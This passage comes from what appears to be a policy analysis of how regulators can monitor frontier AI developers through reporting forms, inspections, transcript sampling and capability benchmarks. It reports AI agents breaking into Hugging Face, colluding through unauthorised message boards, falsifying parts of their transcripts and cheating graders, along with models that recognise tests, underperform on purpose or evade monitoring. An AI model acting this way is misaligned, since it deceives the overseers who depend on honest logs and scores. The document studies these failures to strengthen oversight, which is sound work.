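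Written questions from a distance don't give that access. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, asked Anthropic whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, whether the company had collected network logs, and who was responsible for reading them. An inspector might well have started with the same questions, but the company chose what to show Casar. In his follow-up letter of 2 September, he complained that it had not fully answered most of his questions and had not released the logs.

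### Detailed filings are useful to thieves

Publishing a full account of a company's defences would help anyone trying to get past them. Charnock and colleagues make this point about the safeguards on models that companies use internally, and add that a misaligned model (one pursuing goals its developer did not intend) could also exploit the details. They recommend that companies publish only summaries or redacted versions and send the sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders through secure channels.

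The public version of Anthropic's report lists its ten security controls but leaves out the company's caveats on six of them, without identifying the six. Only readers of the full version can see where the controls fall short. Removing the caveats is probably the right choice, but it means that outsiders can't use the public list to judge how effective the controls are.

Even when developers report through secure channels, the regulator must protect the reports it receives. A thief who obtained a single file showing which controls each of five developers lacked would know whom to attack and where to begin. The regulator can limit the damage by collecting less. It could use a form to ask whether each control exists, when someone last tested it, and whether the company has fixed what the test found. The test report could stay at the company, where an inspector reads it without taking a copy.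 This division of labour also makes sense because the details that would help a thief most are usually the ones that take an expert to interpret.

### Lists can still raise the floor

The controls on a list can stop weaker attackers even if passing the check proves little about defense against the strongest ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find that meaningful improvements are possible at every level, and their two lowest levels mostly extend ordinary good practice. Many of these measures are easy to check. An official who isn't an expert can ask how many accounts have permanent access to the weights, and can notice if the number has tripled since the last report.

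The experience of victims in the 2026 incidents supports this argument. Irregular says its scenario accidentally matched a real site that lacked several common security practices, so most frontier models could easily break into it. Basic precautions there might have kept the models out even though the isolation had failed. As more people gain access to models that can find such weaknesses, basic precautions should prevent more attacks, although they will do little against a state willing to spend years on one target.

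The main danger is that readers take a completed list as proof of more than it covers. An overseer can reduce this danger by stating at the top of the form which kind of attacker the controls are meant to stop, so that readers don't mistake adequate protection against ordinary criminals for protection against a state. The overseer should also expect the list to become less informative as companies comply. When all five developers answer yes to every question, the answers no longer help an inspector decide where to look, but the form still makes it harder for a company to quietly drop a control to save money.

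## How much of internal deployment can a form capture?

Good security keeps a model inside the company but doesn't limit how the company uses it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) explains why internal use carries its own risks. Companies usually use their most capable models for weeks or months before the public can. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Models used internally may have access to training systems and security controls, some versions lack the usual safety filters, and few outsiders get to test them.

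A company can count or log much of how its staff use a model, so forms may capture more of internal deployment than the first sorting of indicators allowed. That sorting left internal deployment to inspectors because the risk depends on how staff use the model.

### What developers already have to report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to send state officials a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses, according to the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page from Cal OES, the governor's emergency services office. Each developer's public safety framework must also describe how it manages these risks, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Delaney and colleagues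 point out that New York's RAISE Act has almost the same wording.

SB 53 settles who reports, to whom and roughly when, but leaves the contents of the summary open. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly notes that the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose about managing catastrophic risk. One company could send 40 pages covering every internal model and another could send a paragraph, and both would have summarized an assessment. Officials couldn't compare the two, and they might not even be able to compare one company's summary with its last one, because the company can change what it covers.

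Only the officials who receive the internal-use summaries might ever see them, because developers submit them confidentially. The law, as published on the legal website Counsel Stack, lets officials pass reports of critical safety incidents to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. Outsiders might therefore never find out if officials ignore a worrying answer.

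The EU's Code of Practice is a little more specific. Signatories must describe to the European AI Office how they have used a model and expect to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The Code defines "use" to include the company's own use. But it binds only signatories, and the EU's AI Act doesn't say explicitly whether its duties cover internal use. Charnock and colleagues conclude that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies what a developer should disclose about internal deployments. A company could describe its use as "coding and research", which would also be true of all its competitors.

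### Two proposed templates

Charnock and colleagues try to fill the gap with 15 questions under four headings: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. The questions cover any model whose work shapes the company's own AI development, such as writing training code or testing other models, even if customers can also use it. This is sensible because an error in training code does the same damage whether or not the public can use the model that wrote it.

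Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, organize their reporting standard around two threats: a model that takes harmful actions on its own initiative, and an employee or contractor who misuses, steals or alters a model. For each threat, the company reports on means (whether the model or person could cause serious harm without anyone noticing), motive (whether they are inclined to) and opportunity (whether the access controls and monitoring would give them a chance to). The company uses this information to build a safety case, a structured argument that the deployment is acceptably safe.

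The table sorts examples from both templates by the kind of answer they need.

| Kind of answer | Charnock and colleagues | Delaney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews; approximate number of employees with access | Number of people at each level of access; share of known bad behaviour that a monitoring system catches |
| Category | Types of task; whether models typically run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days | Whether models can run commands, and with what privileges; whether the company logs all interactions |
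| Judgement | How the model's abilities differ from those of public models; what the company would do about worrying behaviour | Whether the model is inclined to cause harm; why misbehaviour seen at another company is unlikely here |

Of the 15 questions in Charnock and colleagues' template, roughly five can be answered with a number, four could be answered from a menu, and six need a written account. More than half of the template would therefore fit on a standard form, which counts against the claim that internal deployment is hard to capture that way.

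But the questions that fit a form best aren't necessarily the most useful. Charnock and colleagues pick four disclosures to start with, and only one is a number, the share of training changes that an expert reviews. The other three cover worrying behaviour and planned responses, differences from public models, and safety mitigations. They also considered asking how many internal deployments a company has at one time and how long each has lasted, which are both easy to count, but judged these less important. They chose the four for their importance, but also to limit the burden and risk for companies.

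Some of the numbers are less comparable than they look. Suppose two companies each report that experts review 90% of changes to their training code. An engineer at one company reads the code and runs it, while an engineer at the other reads a summary written by the model that made the change before approving it. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty in measuring the share of a company's software tasks that a model can complete. Somebody has to decide what counts as one task, and how much human help the model can get and still be credited with completing it.

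A form can capture the means and opportunity parts of a safety case much more easily than the motive part. Evidence about means comes largely from scored tests, and evidence about opportunity comes largely from permissions and logs. Motive is harder to test because models can recognize that they are in a test and behave better than they otherwise would, so a good score may show only that the model recognized the test. Figures on human motives are also ambiguous, since a company that flagged no employees as possible insider threats may have a trustworthy workforce or may not have looked for threats.

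This unevenness is likely to matter more over time. Delaney and colleagues expect that arguments that a model lacks the means to cause harm will weaken as models improve, and that arguments about motive will become the most important in the long run. A form that covers means well but motive badly would then be informative mainly about models too weak to be a concern.

Both templates call for a report at least every three months, and sooner after an important change. Charnock and colleagues leave the definition of "significant change" to future work. Delaney and colleagues propose an update within 14 days if new evidence undermines the previous safety case. The company has to notice the change and admit that it matters, so the timing of an early report depends on the same judgement that the report is meant to let outsiders check. The quarterly deadline is a useful backstop because it doesn't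 depend on the company's judgement.

Delaney and colleagues also want companies to explain any evidence they leave out and to present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions. An official can notice a missing explanation without much expertise, but she needs expertise to tell whether a company has chosen a strong counterargument or one it can easily answer.

Neither template provides a way to check the answers. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could embarrass them if the truth came out. That deterrent works only if someone can find out the truth. Delaney and colleagues say outright that "reporting alone is not sufficient". As an example of stronger checks, Charnock and colleagues cite a 2026 exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

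### Measuring how much AI research is automated

Using AI to do AI research deserves its own measures because it could speed up every other risk. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, ARI's policy blueprint, would require each covered developer to file a confidential quarterly report on this use and to report any material change within four business days of discovering it. ARI modelled these filings on the quarterly and event-driven reports that US public companies send to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

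ARI puts auditable measures first. The main example is the share of compute that goes to autonomous work in each category of research. If a company uses 2 million chip-hours for research in a quarter, and AI agents start and run jobs that take 500,000 of them, the share is 25%. An outsider could recompute it from the records of who started each job if agents have their own accounts. If agents work through engineers' accounts, their jobs will be recorded as human work.

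The share can also change for reasons unrelated to automation. If the company's engineers launch an extra training run of 2 million chip-hours in the next quarter, the share falls to 12.5%, even though the agents do as much as before. And an agent that chooses the data for a training run may use very little compute, but its choice affects everything trained on those data. An overseer should therefore ask for the chip-hours as well as the percentage, and shouldn't treat either as a measure of the agents' influence.

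A company's own estimates, such as how many hours a researcher would have needed for the same work, rank second in ARI's scheme. One engineer might estimate that an agent's overnight work saved her 40 hours, while a colleague would have said ten. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic has reported that its staff were on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview. That figure is closer than compute share to what an overseer wants to know, but an outsider can't recompute it. ARI's ordering is right for a form, but it favours what can be checked over what matters most, so an inspector has to assess what the form misses.

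Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) offer a wider set of 14 metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Their main concern is what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap if agents produce more code than people can check, or narrow it, for example by freeing researchers to spend more time checking. Counting automated work alone can't show whether the gap is widening or narrowing.

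For confidential reports to governments, Chan and colleagues consider four metrics promising:

| Metric | What a form could hold | What would still need interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Compute as a share of research spending | A percentage from the accounts | Whether it rose because of automation or because chips became more expensive |
| How compute is divided among research activities | Chip-hours for each activity | Which activity a mixed job belongs to |
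| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Survey answers after each decision | Whether the AI advised or in effect decided |
| Incidents in which AI tried to subvert research | Number and severity | What counts as an attempt, and how many the company missed |

The last metric shows why Chan and colleagues recommend using several together. A company that detects few attempts may have well-behaved models or poor monitoring. An overseer could distinguish the two with another of their metrics, the share of deliberate test attacks that a company's monitoring catches. Suppose company A detects 12 real attempts and catches 80% of test attacks, while company B detects three and catches 10%. Dividing detected attempts by the catch rate gives a rough estimate of 15 attempts at company A and 30 at company B, which reverses the ranking. The estimate is rough because, as Chan and colleagues warn, a model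 told to misbehave may act differently from one that misbehaves unprompted.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is a more direct measure. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude, under human supervision, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic said it used its own models to make the ratings.

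The index is more relevant than a count of chip-hours because it concerns who leads the work. But the rating model could consistently overrate or underrate its own contribution, or that of a closely related model. Replacing it with a newer model could also change the result even if the work stayed the same. The company has a stake in the result too, since a high figure would impress customers and a low one would attract less regulation. An overseer could test the index by having people rate a random sample of 200 of the rated tasks without seeing the model's answers. If they also concluded that Claude had led about 52 of them, and mostly the same ones, the index would deserve more trust.

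### When is human oversight meaningful?

ARI's filings would also cover how well people supervise automated research. Companies would report the share of autonomous outputs that a person examined and describe their oversight against a test. Its conditions include whether people can and do step in before an output enters the company's wider research, whether outputs are few and slow enough to assess properly, whether the supervisor has enough information and resources to verify safety, and whether the review process keeps people in material control of autonomous decisions.

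A company can count how often reviewers stopped or changed something and calculate how long they spent on each output. Suppose agents make 12,000 changes to a company's code each week, and reviewers have 600 hours to check them. The reviewers can spend three minutes on each change if they check them all, or half an hour on each if they check 10%. A company that checks every change would report a 100% review rate, but it may catch fewer problems than one that checks 10%.

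Even with these figures, someone has to judge whether three minutes is enough. It may be ample for a spelling correction but far too short for a new training method. Intervention counts are ambiguous too, since a reviewer who rejects one change in 1,000 may be working with excellent agents or may have stopped reading. The last two conditions depend even more on context. An inspector could sit beside a reviewer for an afternoon, ask her to explain a change she has just approved, and see what happens when she rejects one that a senior researcher wants. A standard form is unlikely to capture the same information.

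### What METR learned at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. An outside investigation of the break-in shows what inspectors can add. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, then spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, had more than 70,000 messages and files that agents exchanged, and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

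OpenAI had planned only the first visit, which lasted two days. For the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a broader one with 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. The return visits also corrected misunderstandings. The team had thought a term in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. A company filling in a form could make the same sort of mistake, and there would be no return visit to correct it.

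| What METR found | Could a form have held it? |
|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had communicated | Yes, as a number, but only after someone knew to look |
| About 700 of them took part in the attack | Yes, in an incident report afterwards |
| The agents' apparent motive was mainly to learn how the test was scored, and not to steal the answers | Only as free text, based on someone's reading of the transcripts |
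| Agents wrongly expected a grader to read their transcripts for signs of cheating | Only as free text, and hardly anyone would have thought to ask |
| Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts | Yes, but this also casts doubt on other answers based on such records |

The agents' motive affects what OpenAI should fix. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they went looking for a way to deceive the grader. Locking the answers away more securely might have helped if the agents had wanted the answers, but METR's account suggests that giving them impossible tasks was part of the problem. A form that recorded the number of agents, the target and the dates would not have shown that the tasks played a part.

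The falsified records raise a problem for auditable measures in general. An auditor who recalculates a figure from a company's logs normally worries that the company has altered them, but here the agents had altered them, apparently as small experiments. METR found no sign of larger alterations but couldn't rule them out. Before an overseer relies on a figure from such logs, someone should check whether the models being measured can change them.

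A form might still have helped before the attack. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorized message boards since at least May. If anyone at the company recognized this at the time, the company could have reported it on a form due at the end of June, in answer to a question such as "Have your models communicated with one another in ways you did not authorize?" An honest yes would have given an inspector a reason to visit before the attack began on 11 July. That question relies on hindsight, though, and a form drafted before the attack might not have included it.

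### The limits of the investigation

METR's team had good access but little control over the scope. OpenAI set the period under investigation, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These didn't cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its planned fixes, or whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. The team could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems itself. It also couldn't query the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had taken that model out of use. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that the company removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted.

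METR also says that its staff knew while drafting that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in the future, and that this influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. But the arrangement was voluntary, and a supervisor with legal powers wouldn't have to worry as much about being invited back.

The quantity of material caused the most serious problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the team used roughly $400,000 in free credits to analyse them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model made errors, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and might have made the agents' conduct look better than it was. The team couldn't rule out that it had misled them deliberately. Anthropic's index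 has a similar weakness, because there too a company's own models judge the work of its models, but METR's staff checked some of the analysis by hand and published the problems they found.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants investigators to trace misbehaviour back to the training that produced it and judge whether the planned repairs would work. METR expects this fuller investigation could take weeks or months. An overseer can't investigate every unusual event this thoroughly, which is another reason to use routine reports to decide which ones to investigate.

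### How many transcripts should someone read?

Random review could make such decisions less dependent on luck. Suppose a behaviour occurs in one transcript in 1,000, and a reader examines 300. The chance that a single transcript doesn't contain the behaviour is 0.999, so the chance of catching it at least once is:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26

That chance is 26%, even if the reader misses nothing. The next table gives the chances for larger samples and for more and less common behaviours.

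| Transcripts read | Behaviour in 1 in 100 | Behaviour in 1 in 1,000 | Behaviour in 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | Over 99% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | Over 99% | 95% | 26% |

The chances of catching rare behaviour depend on how many transcripts someone reads, and hardly at all on what share of the total they make up. A company that reviews 1% of its transcripts will read 50 if it has 5,000, and 50,000 if it has 5 million. ARI's proposed sampling rate, the share of outputs that a person examined, is a good guide to how much work goes unchecked, but an overseer also needs the number examined to judge whether the review would catch rare behaviour.

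People can't read long transcripts in such quantities. A transcript of a million tokens contains about 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 300 would take one person 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of work. An AI could read more. If the behaviour occurs in one in 1,000 transcripts, an AI that read 3,000 and recognized it 80% of the time would have about a 91% chance of catching it at least once, compared with 26% for a person who read 300 and missed nothing. If the AI also raised a false alarm on 2% of transcripts, people would have to check about 60 harmless ones by hand.

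The 91% figure depends on the AI reader's mistakes being random. If the AI reader consistently and wrongly marks a certain kind of behaviour as harmless, as METR's did to some extent, having it read ten times as many transcripts will not help. So people should read a small random sample of the transcripts it marked harmless, or at least random passages from them.

The source of the sample also matters. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July test. Even if there had been 100,000, the 1,200 that used the message board would have made up 1.2%, and a random sample of 300 transcripts would have had about a 97% chance of including at least one of theirs. If the company had drawn the 300 from all its internal use that month, the chance might have been tiny. An inspector should therefore draw most of the sample from projects that are new, run for days or give agents unusual freedom.

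### Using the figures to decide when to visit

Officials who collected figures on internal deployment through a form would still not know which ones should alarm them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both publish measures of automated research, including staff productivity, but that neither has proposed a level at which they would trigger limits. Chan and colleagues don't set one either. With so little experience to go on, any cap on automation would be close to a guess.

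Deciding when to send an inspector is easier than setting a cap, because a mistake does less harm. An overseer could arrange a visit whenever the share of training changes made without expert review doubles, for example, or when agents that used to work unsupervised for hours begin to do so for days. An unnecessary visit wastes a few days of the inspector's time, while a badly set cap may stop useful research or allow something dangerous to continue with official approval. The inspector's findings could also show which figures are worth watching and give officials better grounds for setting a cap later.

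## Can emerging capabilities be tracked with fixed measures?

Figures on internal deployment describe what a company lets its models do, but an overseer also needs to know what the models can do. A standard form covers only the abilities that officials thought of when they wrote it. Suppose they write a form in January with questions on hacking, biology and AI research. If a model develops a dangerous ability in another field in June, companies can answer every question truthfully without mentioning it.

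A possible example came in late 2026, when US security agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography. Eight companies, including Google and OpenAI, joined the government in urging a rapid switch to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. In his newsletter *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz warns that AI will gain abilities nobody had considered, though he wrote before the details were clear. A form for reporting how well models find software flaws could easily have missed progress on the mathematics behind encryption.

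Even when the form includes an ability, the score may depend on choices that the form doesn't record. The test may also become too easy, or the model may detect it and behave differently.

### One model, three time horizons

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do is METR's time horizon. METR gives a model more than 100 tasks, mostly in software, and ranks them by how long they take people. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of 12 hours therefore refers to tasks that would take a person 12 hours, and the model may finish them much faster, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. The curve has this form:

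p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and about 70 minutes at 80%. Those two points give a k of about 0.6, and on the same curve the horizon at 90% success would be about 18 minutes. A company asked for "the time horizon" could report any of these three horizons.

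A form can easily standardize the success rate, but a rule for cheating is harder to standardize, as METR found when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

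| How METR treats cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR trusts |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for finding loopholes, although an overseer worried about hacking might also want to know about that skill. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

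A form could require companies to apply METR's usual rule and report separately the share of attempts that involved cheating. That would make the figures easier to compare, but someone would still have to detect the cheating. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so two companies could follow the same rule and still get different results.

### What the software around the model adds

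A model takes a test through a harness, the software that gives it information and carries out its actions. The harness can affect the score as much as the model does. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games, and ARC Prize compares the number of actions a model needs with the median among people who completed the same level.

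In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. Scores with the Standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting.

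It is easy to overlook which harness produced a score. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness (Standard), as The Next Web itself had done. Astra's score was almost 13 times Sol's in that comparison, but about eight times Sol's when both used the same harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown in July that keeping the reasoning and compressing conversations could triple Sol's score.

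Strands Agents claims that Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95% with its harness, against the model's official 30.16%. The vendor is reporting on its own product, but if the claim is right, much of the apparent gap between Opus 5 and Astra came from software that a user can replace.

ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result because the Standard harness gives a fair comparison between models, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Overseers also need both, because they can track progress with a fixed harness, but a criminal who obtains a model will use whatever harness works best. The form should therefore have one column for the score under fixed conditions and another for the best score anyone has achieved. The second column is less standardized than it looks, because a company that spends a week improving its harness will probably report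 a higher score than one that spends a day.

### How quickly a benchmark wears out

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports a best score of about 5% when the test came out in July 2025 and 97.6% in September 2026. A company filing at the end of each quarter would have reported only four scores before the test stopped distinguishing between the best models. OpenAI said Astra had reached the test's ceiling.

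The first and last scores came from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, in an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections probably explain little of the rise from 5% to 97.6%, but an official comparing two consecutive quarters could mistake a change in the test for a change in the models.

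Tests of dangerous skills also become less useful as models approach the top score. On ExploitBench, a security test, Sol scored 78.5% and Astra 100%, according to Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI. On the harder ExploitGym, they scored 30.3% and 42.4%, so that test can still measure improvement in the next model. An overseer can delay the problem by using several tests of different difficulty and adding a harder one before the best models reach the top of the current ones.

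The time horizon has no maximum score, but METR can estimate it well only if some tasks are too hard for the model. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and that METR's confidence interval then ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. The title of its November post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the difficulty remains.

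New tasks also change old results. When METR revised its tasks and testing software in January 2026, its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. An overseer should therefore have companies run several old models on both versions of a test before replacing it, which requires companies to keep those models available.

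Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, should stay useful for longer. A perplexity of eight means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so a lower figure is better. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI published the perplexity its models had after their initial training and suggested it as a shared way to track the pace of progress. It is easy to calculate, but companies would have to use the same text and allow for differences in how they divide it into tokens. It also misses whatever a model learns in later training. Like training compute, it is a proxy for general capability, so an official couldn't use it to tell whether a model had become better at designing a virus.

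Benchmarks remain useful even after the best models get near-perfect scores on them. A model's poor score on an easy biology test, despite a serious effort to get good answers, is evidence that it can't give an amateur much help. If a model gets a perfect score, the company needs harder tests to argue that the model isn't dangerous, although the score doesn't show that it is. Old benchmarks can therefore remain on the form for smaller models.

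### When the model recognizes the test

A model's ability to recognize a test, called evaluation awareness, makes its motives hard to measure. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and the evaluation organization Apollo Research trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this belief itself reduced covert actions. They couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognizing tests.

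The problem has continued with newer models. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason extensively about the test environment. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warns that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. Ability scores are at risk as well as behaviour scores. METR's February 2026 progress report notes that capable models may hold back on other evaluations too, and describes automated monitors that look for deliberate underperformance.

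After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. According to OpenAI's launch page for Astra, Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. The 0% alone can't show whether Astra has learned to respect limits or to recognize tests of them. METR considers Sol's visible misconduct mildly reassuring because it shows that OpenAI can detect such behaviour. If future models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

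Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that current models don't seem to be gaming their tasks in pursuit of any goal that lasts much beyond the task. That makes it less likely that a long-term plan is distorting today's scores, but a model could still behave better in tests than elsewhere because its training rewarded good behaviour in situations that looked like tests.

An overseer can collect part of the relevant evidence on a form. Suppose a company tests a model 1,000 times, and in 600 of the transcripts the model writes that it suspects a test. It misbehaves in none of those 600 and in ten of the other 400. The overall rate is 1%, but the rate among the 400 is 2.5%, which may be a better guide to ordinary use. The comparison isn't perfect, because the less obvious tests may also have differed in how strongly they encouraged misbehavior. The form should still have separate entries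 for the two groups.

This works only if the model writes down what it suspects. METR credits OpenAI with not training its models against their written reasoning, because such training could teach them to hide their intentions. Companies can report on a standard form whether they train on that reasoning, and officials need to know this before they rely on what the reasoning seems to show.

### How to standardize the report

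An overseer can standardize how companies describe their tests, even though it can't specify in advance which abilities will matter. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard with six headings for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts and provide a three-page template for developers.

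| Heading | What the developer reports | What a reader can then assess |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The dangerous ability that the test represents, with a sample question | Whether the test has much to do with a real threat |
| Test construction and scoring | The number and format of the questions, and how the developer graded the answers | Whether the score is reliable |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the active safeguards, and the prompts and tools used | Whether the testers brought out the model's full ability |
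| Model performance | The scores, the number of runs and the uncertainty | Whether a difference could be due to chance |
| Baseline performance | How well people did on the same test, and who they were | Whether the score is high by human standards |
| Interpretation | The developer's conclusion and how the results support it | Whether the conclusion follows |

STREAM covers biology and chemistry, but reporting under the same headings would have revealed the choices behind Sol's time horizon and Astra's two scores. The rule on cheating belongs under scoring and the harness under elicitation. Officials can check most of the first five headings for completeness without much expertise, but they need an expert to decide whether the sample question represents a real threat and whether the conclusion is sound.

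*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed et al., 2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with the standard. The reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the most detailed available. Each included useful details that the others lacked, but all three were weak on sample questions and full test conditions. The gaps in test conditions are more serious, given how much Astra's score depended on them. Newer reports may be better, but even these relatively open companies left out different things when each could choose its own format.

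Reporting varied more widely across the industry. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found that Meta described Llama's cyber tests in minimal detail and gave no numerical results, while another company reported its results in detail and published the tests.

Some of this detail could help someone build a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* would make the main findings and the study's limitations public, share full threat models and detailed methods only within trusted networks, and keep a model's specific weaknesses private. Officials could therefore use a confidential form to collect more than a public report contains, and compare the sample questions that companies have good reason not to publish.

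Outside evaluators' working conditions can also be reported in a standard form. Several evaluation groups have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard with questions about these conditions and conflicts of interest. According to NPR, the biosecurity group SecureBio used it to disclose that OpenAI had agreed to five business days for testing Astra before release, but that SecureBio got only four. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to the standard. A reader who knows this will be less reassured where SecureBio found no problem.

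A company can fill in every STREAM heading and still be describing a poor test, though readers would at least be able to see what was wrong with it. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, a study of 445 AI evaluations found that papers often failed to define what they were measuring and claimed more than their evidence supported.

### Who decides that a model has crossed a threshold?

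Someone has to decide what the scores mean. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. It paused the internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, the company placed Astra at the Critical level, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

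Suppose OpenAI had been required to state on a form in mid-August whether any of its models had reached that level. "No" would have been misleading, and "yes" would have claimed more than the company had established. A third option, "we cannot rule it out", would have let it answer accurately. But two companies with the same test results could still tick different boxes, because one might tick "no" unless danger had been proven, while the other might do so only if safety had been. The more careful company would then look more dangerous. The overseer can reduce this problem by specifying who bears the burden of proof, for example by assuming a model has reached the level until its developer shows otherwise, but someone must still judge whether the developer's evidence is sufficient.

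An evaluator may also reach a conclusion without a reliable score. METR judged that Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, although it trusted none of its three time-horizon estimates for the model. It relied on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. In an earlier assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR considered both the model's time horizon and the absence of worrying changes to its design and training. If an official had applied a numerical cutoff to Sol, the result could have depended entirely on the rule for scoring cheating.

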